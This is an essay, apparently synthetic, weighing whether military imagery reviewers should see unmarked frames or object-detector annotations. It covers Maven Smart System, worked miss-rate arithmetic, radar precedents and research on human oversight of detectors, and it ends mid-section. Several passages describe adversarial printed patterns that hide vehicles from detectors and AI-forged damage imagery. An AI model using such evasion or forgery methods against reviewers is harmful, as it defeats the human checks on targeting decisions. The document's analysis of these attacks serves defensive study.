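# Raw sensor imagery or machine annotations: what human reviewers of military imagery should be shown

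## What a reviewer can be shown, and how imagery can be manipulated

In imagery review, a person checks a picture or video before it supports a military decision, such as approving a target. This reviewer now often sees the image with annotations already drawn on it by a detector, which is software that finds and classifies objects. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, gives each box a label and a confidence score, and in video adds a line showing the path an object has taken.

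A reviewer might be shown a drone frame of a farm road with three boxes, each labelled "truck" with a score above 0.8. The detector missed a fourth truck, which is in plain view forty metres behind the others. The reviewer has to report how many vehicles there are. If she could see the frame without the boxes, she might find the fourth truck, and might even see that someone had fixed a printed pattern to its roof to fool the software. Or she might spend an extra minute confirming the three trucks the detector had correctly identified, while other frames wait.

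Annotated screens are fairly new. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, goes back to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it. Maven's software took over finding and labelling objects, and analysts moved from scanning everything to supervising. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, has spread widely. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes an official as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems. But Pierson, a former head of analysis at the US agency for imagery intelligence, complains that much of American intelligence still searches its imagery by hand, so annotated screens are not yet the rule everywhere.

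### From the sensor to the screen

The fourth truck dropped out somewhere between the camera and the screen, and it matters where.

In an ordinary digital camera, the sensor turns light into an electrical signal, and a converter turns the signal into numbers. *ReRAW* (2025) describes the result as a single grid of values, each proportional to the brightness of the scene at that point. Each point has recorded only one colour, so the grid is not yet a full-colour picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the next steps. A processor subtracts the sensor's built-in offset, replaces dead pixels with estimates from their neighbours, fills in the missing colours, corrects the colour balance and narrows the range of brightness to what a display can show. Finally, it compresses and encodes the picture, for instance as a JPEG.

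Much of the information a camera records is lost before the image reaches a reviewer. Cameras record at up to about 24 bits, according to *RAWDet-7* (2026), but the finished picture has 8 bits for each colour. This reduces as many as about 16.8 million levels to 256. Compression for a weak radio link removes more, sometimes including the fine detail that would reveal manipulation.

These three papers are about general-purpose cameras, but military sensors are more varied. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, which sets the standards for US military video, distinguishes visible-light and infrared sensors, which produce images directly, from radar and lidar (ranging by laser), whose data must be converted before anyone can view them. Even the least processed radar image a reviewer could ask for is therefore computed from the sensor's data.

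The detector usually comes after all this. *ReRAW* gives the conventional order as sensor data, then a picture made for people, then computer vision on that picture. Some detectors, such as the one in *ILLRAW* (2026), work directly on sensor-level data. But in the conventional order the software and the reviewer start from the same picture, so the pixels of the fourth truck were available to both, and the loss happened in the detector.

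A detector outputs a list of objects, each with box coordinates, a class label and often a confidence score (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). Later software works from this list without going back to the image. *The standard exchange of motion indicators by image-based trackers* (Randall and Antonisse, 2011) divides a video tracker into five stages. Motion detection is the second stage and tracks are assembled in the later ones, so an object lost at the second stage never reaches the fifth. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about cameras on drones and masts, where every later count, track and alert depends on what the detector found or missed.

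Software draws the boxes around targets only at the last step, when the video is displayed. ImpleoTV's *stanag 4609 isr video* (2025), a software vendor's guide to the NATO video standard, describes a format that carries the number of targets, their positions in the frame, their track numbers and the confidence levels as data alongside the video. The company's player reads that data and draws the marks over both the video and a map, and ImpleoTV's *VMTI (MISB 0903.X)* explains how to switch off the map overlay. Imagery and data can even travel as separate streams, as Geospatial Intelligence Forum's *Standards for Motion* noted in 2011.

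If a system sends its annotations as data alongside full-frame video, the reviewer's computer already has the unmarked picture and can show it with a change of display setting. If the software has burned the boxes into the video, someone has to send a second, unmarked copy. Some links carry only image chips, which are small crops around the detected objects. On the farm road, such a link would deliver crops of three trucks but no image of the fourth, which the software did not detect.

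### Two meanings of "raw", and four displays

People who want reviewers to see "the raw imagery" can mean either of two things. In engineering papers on cameras, a raw image is sensor data that has not yet been processed into a picture. Elsewhere, it is an ordinary, finished picture that nobody has marked or masked. Wang and colleagues use "raw" in this second sense for aerial footage that has not yet been labeled and for test images with their backgrounds left in place.

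Most of the debate about what to show reviewers concerns the second kind, unmarked imagery. Sensor-level data may well be useful to a forensic specialist with software and time, but a reviewer cannot count trucks in it until it is converted into a finished picture. Unmarked imagery leaves out the detector's annotations, but it has still been processed and compressed, and an intruder might have reached any of the computers it passed through.

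The same frame can come to the reviewer in four ways:

- Annotated only. The boxes are part of what she sees and she cannot remove them. The fourth truck is on the screen, without a mark, among three objects that have one. (With image chips it is not on the screen at all.)
- Unmarked only. She gets the picture and does all the searching herself. Nothing points to the fourth truck, and nothing points to the other three either.
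- Annotations that she can switch off. Both views are there, and it is up to her whether and when to use the plain one. A reviewer in a hurry may never touch the switch.
- Look-first order. She sees the unmarked frame, records a judgement ("four trucks"), and only then sees the boxes. The procedure makes the choice for her, and it leaves a record of what she thought before the software had a chance to influence her.

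A switch and a look-first order can run on the same equipment, but they require the reviewer to do different things, so a trial of one provides little evidence about the other.

Reviewers only partly control these choices. The founder of Overwatch Imaging, a firm whose detection software serves crews of drones and naval aircraft, told Burgess (2026) in *Overwatch Imaging’s ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, "We sit between the crew member and the sensor." The designers of such software largely determine which of the four displays a crew can have.

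### What manipulation does to each view

Manipulation means changing a scene, an image or a data stream to cause an error by the detector or the reviewer. Unintentional errors look much the same on the screen. The fourth truck could lack a box because it was in shade, or because the detector's training data didn't include that model of truck.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues sort attacks on the accuracy of detectors largely by outcome: the software misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or puts one in the wrong category. These three kinds of attack target the software, while two others change the picture's content or replace the picture altogether.

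The farm road case is an example of hiding an object from the detector. Wang and colleagues study this using a car with a printed adversarial pattern on its roof, which is designed to make a detector fail. The annotated screen shows the car with no box. The unmarked picture also shows the car, with something odd on the roof if the resolution is good enough. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains that changes to a digital image can be too faint for people to see, but such faint changes fade under real light, distance and movement, so a physical pattern has to be visible. If an attacker alters the digital image instead, the unmarked picture may look normal, but it still shows the truck.

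An annotation can give an object the wrong class, such as "truck" for a tank, or mark an object where there is only bare ground. The unmarked picture still shows the tank, or bare ground with perhaps a strange patch on it, so the reviewer can check the label against it. Decoys are harder to catch this way. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded inflatable and wooden tanks, and Russia has painted exact silhouettes of its bombers on runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. The annotated screen would presumably label a decoy tank "tank", and the unmarked picture would also show something that looks like a tank. At most, removing the box leaves the reviewer freer to question details such as a painted bomber's missing shadow.

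Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested all three outcomes in digital images and then with printed patterns in a mock shop without staff. The attacks in the shop could succeed with patterns of various sizes, at various angles and in various lighting, though some classes of product resisted them better than others. Because the test used snacks on a shelf close to a camera rather than vehicles seen from a drone, it gives little idea of how often such a pattern would work in the field. Hiding is the most awkward of the three outcomes for an annotated-only display, since a hidden object leaves no mark on the screen for a reviewer to question. A defensive training method from Wang and colleagues raised a detector's confidence on cars with patterned roofs by up to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the best earlier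 defences.

When someone alters the content of an image, the raw and annotated versions both show the altered content. In March 2026 the Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite images of what it called an American radar in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) established that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain, that the "before" image matched a Google Earth capture down to the positions of the vehicles, and that AI had produced the destruction in the "after" image. A detector run on the "after" image might correctly label the rubble as rubble, and the unannotated version would show the same rubble. Similarly, if someone had erased a truck instead of adding ruins, both versions would show an empty road. The signs of manipulation were in the picture itself, where buildings changed shape and lines did not meet.

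In a replaced picture, even the background is false. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* examined an image that carried an invisible watermark from Google's AI tools. It concluded that AI had probably generated the whole image, because the layout of the base did not match real maps. Both views of such an image are consistent with each other and may have no visible flaws, and the evidence against it is elsewhere, in a map, a time stamp or a second sensor. The fakes from Bahrain and Kuwait were meant for the public and came through social media. They show what these two kinds of manipulation look like, but they are not evidence that anyone has put such an image in front of a military reviewer.

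So a reviewer with unmarked imagery can catch a manipulation of the detector fairly directly, by seeing whether the object is there. If the picture itself has been manipulated, the imagery can reveal this only through flaws the forger left in.

### Noticing the manipulation and being right about the object

In DW's case, Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and verified satellite images show damage there. A viewer who trusted the forged image would have correctly concluded that Iran had hit the base, without noticing that the image was fake.

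The same can happen on the farm road. A reviewer might correctly count four trucks but miss the manipulation because she doesn't notice the pattern on the fourth roof. Another might spot the pattern but be unable to say what kind of vehicle is under it. The first reviewer's count is enough for the decision about this frame. But she won't warn anyone about the pattern, and the detector will keep missing trucks that have it in frames that nobody checks by eye.

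Research on altered images has from early on confused whether people misread an image with whether they can see that it was altered. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 203 people looked at 5,355 handwritten digits, altered so that software would misread them, and named about 95% correctly. The paper took this as a sign that people could not perceive the alterations. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, objected that people had merely stuck to their first reading. They showed 200 people 100 altered digits and asked which wrong digit the machine had seen. 89% of the participants picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict, so the alteration was visible enough to use. Because the participants knew that a machine had misread every digit, the study doesn't show that people would notice the alteration unprompted.

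In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) instead measured how often people noticed that an image had been altered. People almost always missed the smallest changes. This doesn't imply that they would have misjudged what the image showed, since people can correctly name the objects in a picture without noticing that it has been altered.

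### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to report an object that is present, and a false alarm is a report of an object that is not. Any comparison of displays needs both counts. Suppose two reviewers each go through 200 frames, of which 40 contain a truck and 160 do not (the numbers are invented):

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truck present, reported (hit) | 34 | 38 |
| Truck present, not reported (miss) | 6 | 2 |
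| No truck, truck reported (false alarm) | 8 | 24 |
| No truck, none reported (correct rejection) | 152 | 136 |

Reviewer B misses 5% of the trucks and reviewer A misses 15%, but B also raises a false alarm on 15% of the empty frames, against A's 5%. Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for such tasks, treats the ability to tell trucks from background separately from the readiness to say "truck". It measures the ability as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. This gives 1.04 + 1.64 for A and 1.64 + 1.04 for B, or 2.68 for both. The two reviewers are equally good at telling trucks from background, but B needs less evidence to report one. A display that reduces misses may only make reviewers readier to say "truck", without helping them tell trucks from background.

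Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare the trucks are. If the 200 frames contained 2 trucks instead of 40, B's habits would produce about 30 false alarms. Each would waste someone's time or, on a targeting screen, could lead to a mistaken strike.

Hidden objects add to the misses, and fabricated objects add to the false alarms. A tank labeled "truck" counts as both a missed tank and a false truck. The same four counts apply to noticing manipulation. A reviewer who reports tampering on every dusty roof will catch every real pattern, but her false alarms will soon make her warnings nearly useless.

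## The case for showing unmarked imagery

Armies have people review a detector's output before a decision is made so that someone can catch its mistakes. Advocates of showing reviewers unmarked imagery argue that reviewers who see only what the detector marked cannot do this, however careful they are, because they have nothing else to check its output against.

Supporters of showing unmarked imagery argue that a reviewer checking the machine's boxes gives a truck without a box no more attention than the empty ground that fills most of the frame. If there are four trucks on a farm road and the machine marks three, she can correctly confirm a truck in each box and approve the frame with the fourth truck missing from the count.

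In this argument, a reviewer is an independent check if she is no more likely to miss an object when the detector has missed it. Suppose the detector misses 10 trucks out of 100. A reviewer who misses 30% of trucks, whether or not the detector marks them, would find 7 of those 10. A reviewer who looks only at the detector's boxes would find none of them, though she might do very well on the other 90.

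A reviewer who sees unmarked imagery is still not fully independent of the detector, because both work from the same picture and a truck in deep shade is hard for both. The case for unmarked imagery is stronger when the truck carries an adversarial pattern. These patterns are designed to fool software, so there is less reason to expect a person to miss the same truck.

Writers on AI oversight more generally have reached similar conclusions. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which success depends partly on whether the overseer can get the relevant cues in time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists lack of access to the underlying data as one way oversight breaks down, alongside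 excessive speed and institutions that reward it. Its example is reports of officers approving targeting systems' output in as little as twenty seconds. The example also shows a limit of the argument, because an officer with so little time probably would not study an unmarked frame even if she had one.

### Errors that leave nothing on the screen

People can be fairly good at catching software errors that they are shown. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught many of the false matches made by commercial face recognition programs. They caught a smaller share when the programs ran at stricter settings, which produced fewer but harder errors. Each false match was a pair of faces that a person could inspect and reject, but someone who reviews only the proposed matches cannot catch a match that the software missed.

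Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured how often detectors fail in this second way when drones search for missing people. They trained three detectors of different designs on two sets of aerial images, one of wilderness from high altitude and one of actors playing injured or lost people. Then they degraded the test images in nine ways, including smoke, dust, glare and darkness, each at three strengths. Including the clean images, this made 168 combinations of detector, image set and condition. They set each detector's confidence threshold using clean images and didn't change it afterward, since a crew in flight could not keep retuning it.

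On clean images, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. At the strongest darkening, which left about a twentieth of the light and resembled dim dusk, none of the three found anyone in either set. A lower threshold would not have helped, because an accuracy measure that covers every threshold also fell almost to zero. On 300 real drone images taken at dusk or at night, one of the detectors found 2 of the 759 people. Darkness may not explain all of that result, because the night images showed lit city streets, unlike the training images, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani had no daytime images of the same places for comparison.

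When the detectors found someone, the box mostly stayed on the person. The usual failure was that the box disappeared. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that lost detections defeat human oversight. An operator watching a night feed with no boxes cannot tell whether nobody is there or the software has stopped detecting people. Glare had a different effect, raising one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which an operator could hardly overlook.

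These tests measured only detectors, though, and no reviewer took part. An operator who saw the full frame would notice that it was dark, and might therefore distrust a display with no detections marked. It is less certain that she would find the people. At the mildest darkening, one detector still found 45% of the people in the high-altitude images while another found none, so the images contained information that the second detector missed. At the strongest darkening, the sensor may have lost some of that information, and an unmarked image would then lack it too.

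Vinaykumar and Kamasani still think such detectors help in daylight. They recommend telling operators where a detector fails and using onboard sensors to measure the light. Measuring the light would work for dusk, but aircraft have no instrument for detecting adversarial patterns.

A detector can also leave out things that nobody told it to look for. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding. The models mentioned the second finding almost every time when told to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.

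These were language models reading text, and again no human reviewers took part. A vehicle detector has a simpler version of the problem, since it cannot report a strange pattern on a roof if it has no class for one, while a person looking at the frame can. The second look does not have to come from a person, though. In a smaller test of 24 cases, Shin gave a separate model an open-ended instruction to review them, and it restored every omitted finding.

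### The frames that never come up

The annotated frame of the farm road at least contains the fourth truck. But software often ranks the frames or feeds too, and the reviewer sees only those near the top. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) calls this a trap because the software has narrowed a commander's options before the commander starts to weigh them. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces.

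Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Training in scepticism may help with that, but it doesn't help in the triage trap, because the commander never sees the other targets.

The article's main example comes from a training exercise in which Talbert played on the enemy side, whose software was monitoring a hotel's surveillance feeds. A man from the other team slipped out of a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise, and the software ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man by his uneven walk.

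The original footage saved the search, but the analyst went back to it only because data from another sensor suggested that the man had left the building. One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that stored imagery is worth keeping accessible even if nobody watches it live, and that a reviewer needs some reason to open it.

Talbert wants military doctrine to require that systems present competing hypotheses and alternative targets, and wants analysts to have quick access to the source data. Talbert does not call for removing the annotations. Analysts would see the software's recommendation first, and the system would withhold only the confidence score until they had recorded a judgement.

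Giving a reviewer unmarked copies of the selected frames would not solve this problem either, because the software would still have selected them. She would need some frames chosen another way, perhaps at random.

### When the unmarked display wins

A worked example shows how bad the detector has to be before the reviewer does better without its help. All the numbers about the reviewer are invented. With annotations over the full frame, she misses 60% of the trucks that the detector missed and 2% of the trucks that it marked. Without annotations, she misses 30% of all trucks. If the detector misses a share q of the trucks, her miss rate with annotations is

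0.6q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.58q.

If the detector misses 10 of 100 trucks (q = 0.1), a reviewer shown its annotations misses 6 of those 10 and about 2 of the other 90. Her overall miss rate is 7.8%, far below the 30% for unmarked imagery. If the detector misses 90 (q = 0.9), she misses 54 of those and almost none of the other 10, or 54.2% overall. The two displays have equal miss rates when 0.02 + 0.58q = 0.30, or at a q of about 0.48.

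With image chips, she cannot see any truck the detector missed, so the 60% becomes 100% and the tie comes sooner, at a q of about 0.29.

| Share of trucks the detector misses | Missed with boxes over the full frame | Missed with image chips only | Missed with the unmarked frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 30% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 31.4% | 30% |
| 50% | 31.0% | 51.0% | 30% |
| 90% | 54.2% | 90.2% | 30% |

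The result depends heavily on the assumption that boxes double her chance of overlooking an unmarked truck, from 30% on a plain frame to 60%. Experiments would have to test whether boxes narrow attention that much. If they had no such effect, she would miss 30% of the unmarked trucks with or without them, and the annotated full frame would be better at every value of q below 1. There would then be no reason to remove the boxes to reduce misses, though there would still be a good reason to send the full frame instead of chips. The formula leaves out false alarms, which could favour either display.

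The detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested missed 11% to 26% of people in clean images, well below the tie, and 59% to 85% in the thickest smoke, well above it. But a person would also miss more in smoke, so her 30% would not hold there.

### Why this side judges a display under attack

For an ordinary detector in ordinary weather, q may be low and fairly steady, but an opponent can raise it. If he fixes a pattern that fools the detector to every truck in a column, he might raise q from 0.1 to 0.9 for the trucks he most wants to hide, on a day he chooses. In the example, the reviewer's miss rate with annotations would rise from 7.8% to 54.2% that day, while the average over a year of routine frames would barely change. He can also test patterns beforehand on a similar detector and reuse the one that works.

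Supporters of unmarked imagery therefore compare the displays by their worst cases. In the example, the miss rate reaches 60% with annotations over the full frame, when the detector misses everything, but is at most 30% without annotations. Supporters accept more misses on ordinary days in return for the lower worst-case rate.

The tradeoff looks worse when attacks are rarer. The ceiling is also less reliable than it appears in the example, because an opponent who knows that people are searching the unmarked imagery can use nets and decoys against them too. Talbert cites accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from the real forces.

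Ordinary testing gives misses too little weight, partly because the harm they cause is hard to measure. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) modelled software that ranks items for analysts. When the software wrongly promotes an item, it wastes analysts' time, which managers can count. When it wrongly demotes one, nobody can put a defensible value on the loss. Ish and colleagues instead estimated how much risk of a miss remains after a given amount of review. In one of their artificial examples, the less accurate of two systems was more useful to analysts.

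Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security, and that complex systems have increasingly shielded people from data, to some extent by design. But she sees much of this as progress. On US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Advocates of unmarked imagery could accept that example but reply that no adversary is trying to deceive the flight computer during a launch, as one might try to deceive software that annotates military imagery.

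### The radar precedent

Radar operators have faced a similar choice for decades, against opponents trying to deceive them. Masters (1981), in *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation*, a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, describes a manual back-up mode as a standard defence against jamming in tracking radars. An automatic tracker follows a target more accurately than a person can when there is no jamming, but the person often does better when there is. The worked example shows the same kind of reversal, although Masters states it as a general rule and gives no rates.

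NAVAIR's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012) contrasts "raw video", which shows the amplified echoes and the receiver's noise, with "synthetic video", in which a computer removes the noise and draws a symbol for each target. In the handbook's illustration, a weak echo lifts the noise line slightly, and an operator can recognise it as a target, but the computer drops it. Some modern radars keep a raw display beside the synthetic one.

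Operators also had to recognise interference. A US Army radar manual, *TM 11-5840-281-12-1*, explains that metal strips scattered from an aircraft appear as intense clutter over large areas of the screen. It also describes reporting such countermeasures immediately as one of the operator's important duties, because they usually mean that enemy action is coming. A reviewer of imagery could give the same kind of warning about a patterned roof, but only if she noticed it, and a small printed pattern is much less conspicuous than a screen full of clutter.

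Seeing raw video did not always give the operator an advantage over the computer. NAVAIR's illustration includes a faint, intermittent echo that an operator would dismiss as a ghost but the computer accepts as a target. According to the handbook, the computer may be right because it picked up signs of jamming that the operator missed.

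## The case for keeping the annotations

The reviewer in the worked example looked at every frame, which real analysts cannot do. Supporters of annotations start from the imagery that nobody looks at. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that some American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts. Maxar sells imagery and so has reason to stress the volume, but even a tenth of that number would be about 3,100 people. Defense One (2025) quotes a fact sheet describing a "near tripling" of the data reaching analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence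 Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery intelligence.

A reviewer misses every truck in a frame she never opens. Suppose 1,000 frames arrive in a shift, and she can get through all of them with annotations but only 250 without (these numbers are invented too). On unmarked imagery she finds 70% of the trucks in the quarter of the frames she opens, so she misses 82.5% of all the trucks. With annotations over the full frame, she misses 7.8% on an ordinary day and 54.2% on a day when the opponent attacks every frame. To match the 54.2% without annotations, she would have to search about 65% of the frames.

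This argument is about searching, though, and a reviewer who approves targets has far fewer frames to look at and might have time to examine each one properly. But her workload is growing too. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterward, or one every 17 seconds. Manson doesn't consider this a clear success, because she thinks the ability to cross-check is eroding. The faster pace increases the need for a display that reviewers can read quickly, but it also makes them less likely to check what the display shows.

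### Machines first

Pierson, who ran analysis at NGA, makes the fullest case for this side in a paper that covers events up to January 2026. Photo interpreters found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and gave President Kennedy thirteen days to act, but Pierson thinks the next crisis may allow thirteen hours. She worries that Chinese forces will follow troop movements across a theatre in near-real time while American commanders wait for people to go through images one by one. So she calls it a "strategic vulnerability" to rely on manual work when the software is ready.

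She proposes making the machine's first pass the default. Analysts would scan by hand only when a case required it, and would have to justify doing so. They would spend the time saved on working out what an object means and what to do about it. She compares this with radiology, where software makes a first pass, the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis, and AI support has improved the accuracy of mammography.

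Pierson credits Project Maven's success to its narrow aim of automating a single task, and to engineers who kept adjusting the software with analysts using it on live missions. The best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If all 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

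It is hard to say how much of that saving is due to boxes on images, because the system also gathers data from many sources and passes requests along the chain of command. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that before such systems his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that only gathered data and showed analysts plain images might have saved much of the labour. The comparison also leaves out how many targets each cell missed.

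Pierson says that machines do the first sorting faster and more consistently than people, but she gives no miss rates for either. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, is more cautious, saying that algorithms can exceed people "at scale, but not necessarily in accuracy". Scale is enough for much of Pierson's argument. She says China's advantage at sea comes from watching continuously and noticing changes, and does not depend on classifying every ship correctly. If a detector misses 10% of trucks on each pass, and its misses are independent, it will miss only 1% twice in a row. Repeated passes help much less against an adversarial pattern on a roof, because the pattern is still there on the next pass.

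Analysts answer personally for their judgements, so agencies expect AI systems to be accurate, explainable and robust to manipulation all at once. She considers this a higher standard than agencies apply to people, but describes it as risk management that will persist until there is doctrine on handling machine error. She also accepts that targeting needs finer distinctions than general analysis, such as telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that opponents modify and disguise their equipment. She wants continuous retraining because a model trained only once may soon be out of date.

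Retraining can only correct errors that someone has found. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists more feedback from analysts to models among the agency's aims, but analysts cannot report a missed truck if they never noticed it either. Pierson's exception for cases that demand a manual search has the same problem, because a frame with a well-hidden truck looks like any other. Her argument would be more convincing if she set aside some frames for people to search regardless of what the detector had found.

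### What Maven Smart System puts on the screen

Public accounts describe only part of the display. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a platform that brings many sources together in a "single pane of glass", with tools for spotting, classifying and tracking objects. CSIS adds that the software puts a yellow box around potential targets it finds in satellite imagery or drone video. Users validate the software's labels, and in the same interface they can select a detected target, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result.

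No public source establishes whether users can hide the yellow boxes, or whether the person who approves a strike normally sees the whole frame. Probasco interviewed members of the corps and watched a development exercise, but deliberately left out operational details. She reports that users can choose which algorithms to run, and that the interface varies with a user's role and clearance. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) mentions that users can customise their interface while everyone works from the same underlying data. These features might include a switch for the boxes, which would be easy to build.

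The reviewer may be working on a small screen. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan), the company behind the system describes a human approving the target while software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on using a phone or tablet. On a screen that size, a box around a truck makes it much easier to find, and a printed pattern on the next roof would presumably be hard to see with or without boxes.

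### How often the opponent attacks

Supporters of annotations can answer the worst-case comparison with an average over all days. Suppose the opponent attacks one image in a hundred, and that those images contain as many trucks as the others. With annotations, the reviewer's miss rates of 7.8% on ordinary images and 54.2% on attacked ones then average out at

0.99 × 7.8% + 0.01 × 54.2% ≈ 8.3%,

against 30% for unmarked imagery. Even image chips come out at 12.6%. The opponent would have to attack about 48% of all images before a reviewer with annotations over the full frame did as badly as one without them.

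One objection is that the opponent chooses which images to attack. He won't waste patterns on empty fuel trucks if he has missile launchers to hide, so the attacked 1% may be the images that matter most. In the example, 100 of the 10,000 trucks are in attacked images. With annotations, the reviewer misses about 54 of those 100 and 772 of the rest. Without annotations, she misses 30 and 2,970. Removing the annotations therefore lets her find 24 more of the trucks the opponent was trying to hide, but she misses about 2,200 more ordinary ones. That is worth doing only if missing a hidden truck is at least about 91 times as bad as missing an ordinary one.

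The figure of 91 may be too low for a launcher that might fire on a city, but it is far too high for a convoy in which the opponent has put patterns on whatever was nearest. It also depends on the rate of attack, falling to about 8 if the opponent attacks one image in ten. A reviewer who has to choose a single display for all her work must therefore estimate how often attacks happen and what they hide, and an opponent has a strong incentive to mislead her about both.

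### Annotations as a warning

Annotations can also help a reviewer notice manipulation, because she can compare the software's reading of the scene with her own. A box labelled "truck" around a tank, or a box on bare ground, shows her where the detector went wrong. With only the unmarked image, she would see the tank but not know that the detector had labelled it a truck.

Tracks may be more useful still, because they record what happened before she looked. If someone erased a truck from the video halfway along the farm road, the unmarked picture would show an empty road, but the truck's track would end where no truck could have left the road. If an intruder replaced the live feed with old footage, every track would probably jump or break at the same moment. Tracks might also reveal an adversarial pattern if it worked only from some angles, because the fourth truck would gain and lose its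 box as the drone circled.

Reviewers need the underlying image to compare a label with an object, so the case for keeping annotations does not support showing them only a list of detections or dots on a map. Annotations also can't expose a pattern that hides a truck from the detector the whole time, because a truck that never gets a box has no track to break. An intruder who can change the video may be able to change the annotation data as well.

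Tracks also break for innocent reasons, such as trees and shadows. Suppose an opponent has interfered with 1% of tracks and 80% of those break, while 5% of the others break on their own. Interference would then account for about 14% of the broken tracks. A broken track is still much more likely to involve interference than a track picked at random, but a reviewer who investigates six innocent breaks for each one caused by interference may stop investigating.

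Probasco reports that soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. An attack may be harder to notice than this fault, because weather affects everything in view, whereas an opponent may hide a single vehicle. Still, the example shows that people who work with a detector's output every day can learn what its normal behaviour looks like.

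### How reliable the software is

All of these arguments depend on how often the detector is right, and general-purpose AI models still make odd mistakes with pictures. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

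The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during selection, so ordinary questions would produce fewer errors. The models also answer questions about pictures in general, while a detector trained on thousands of aerial images of trucks has a narrower job. For both reasons, the miss rates don't carry over to such a detector. The inconsistency is more worrying for video, where each frame closely resembles the last and a detector that is right about one may be wrong about the next.

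Models did much worse on harder search tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), the best of six models solved 9 of 85 problems that required scanning a picture, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. So people can search a small picture very well when they concentrate on it, and an analyst on a real shift may miss things largely because of the number of pictures and the hours she spends on them. That supports giving her help, but also having her examine the important frames herself.

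Having a second model check the first could strengthen the annotations where the two fail on different images. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models tested before the researchers added the newer GPT-6 Astra failed the same 461 of 2,876 items (16%) on each of three attempts. Checking one model against the other seven would not have helped on those items.

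## Whether annotations draw attention away from the rest of the image

The worked examples in the cases for and against annotations assumed that boxes double a reviewer's chance of overlooking an unmarked truck, from 30% to 60%. Several experiments have measured something like this difference, though with soldiers' headsets, letters on a screen and mammograms instead of military imagery.

### Three ways a box can lead to a miss

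The bright outline of an annotation box may draw a reviewer's eyes before she has decided where to look. She would then notice an unmarked truck late, or not at all if the frame is on the screen for only a few seconds.

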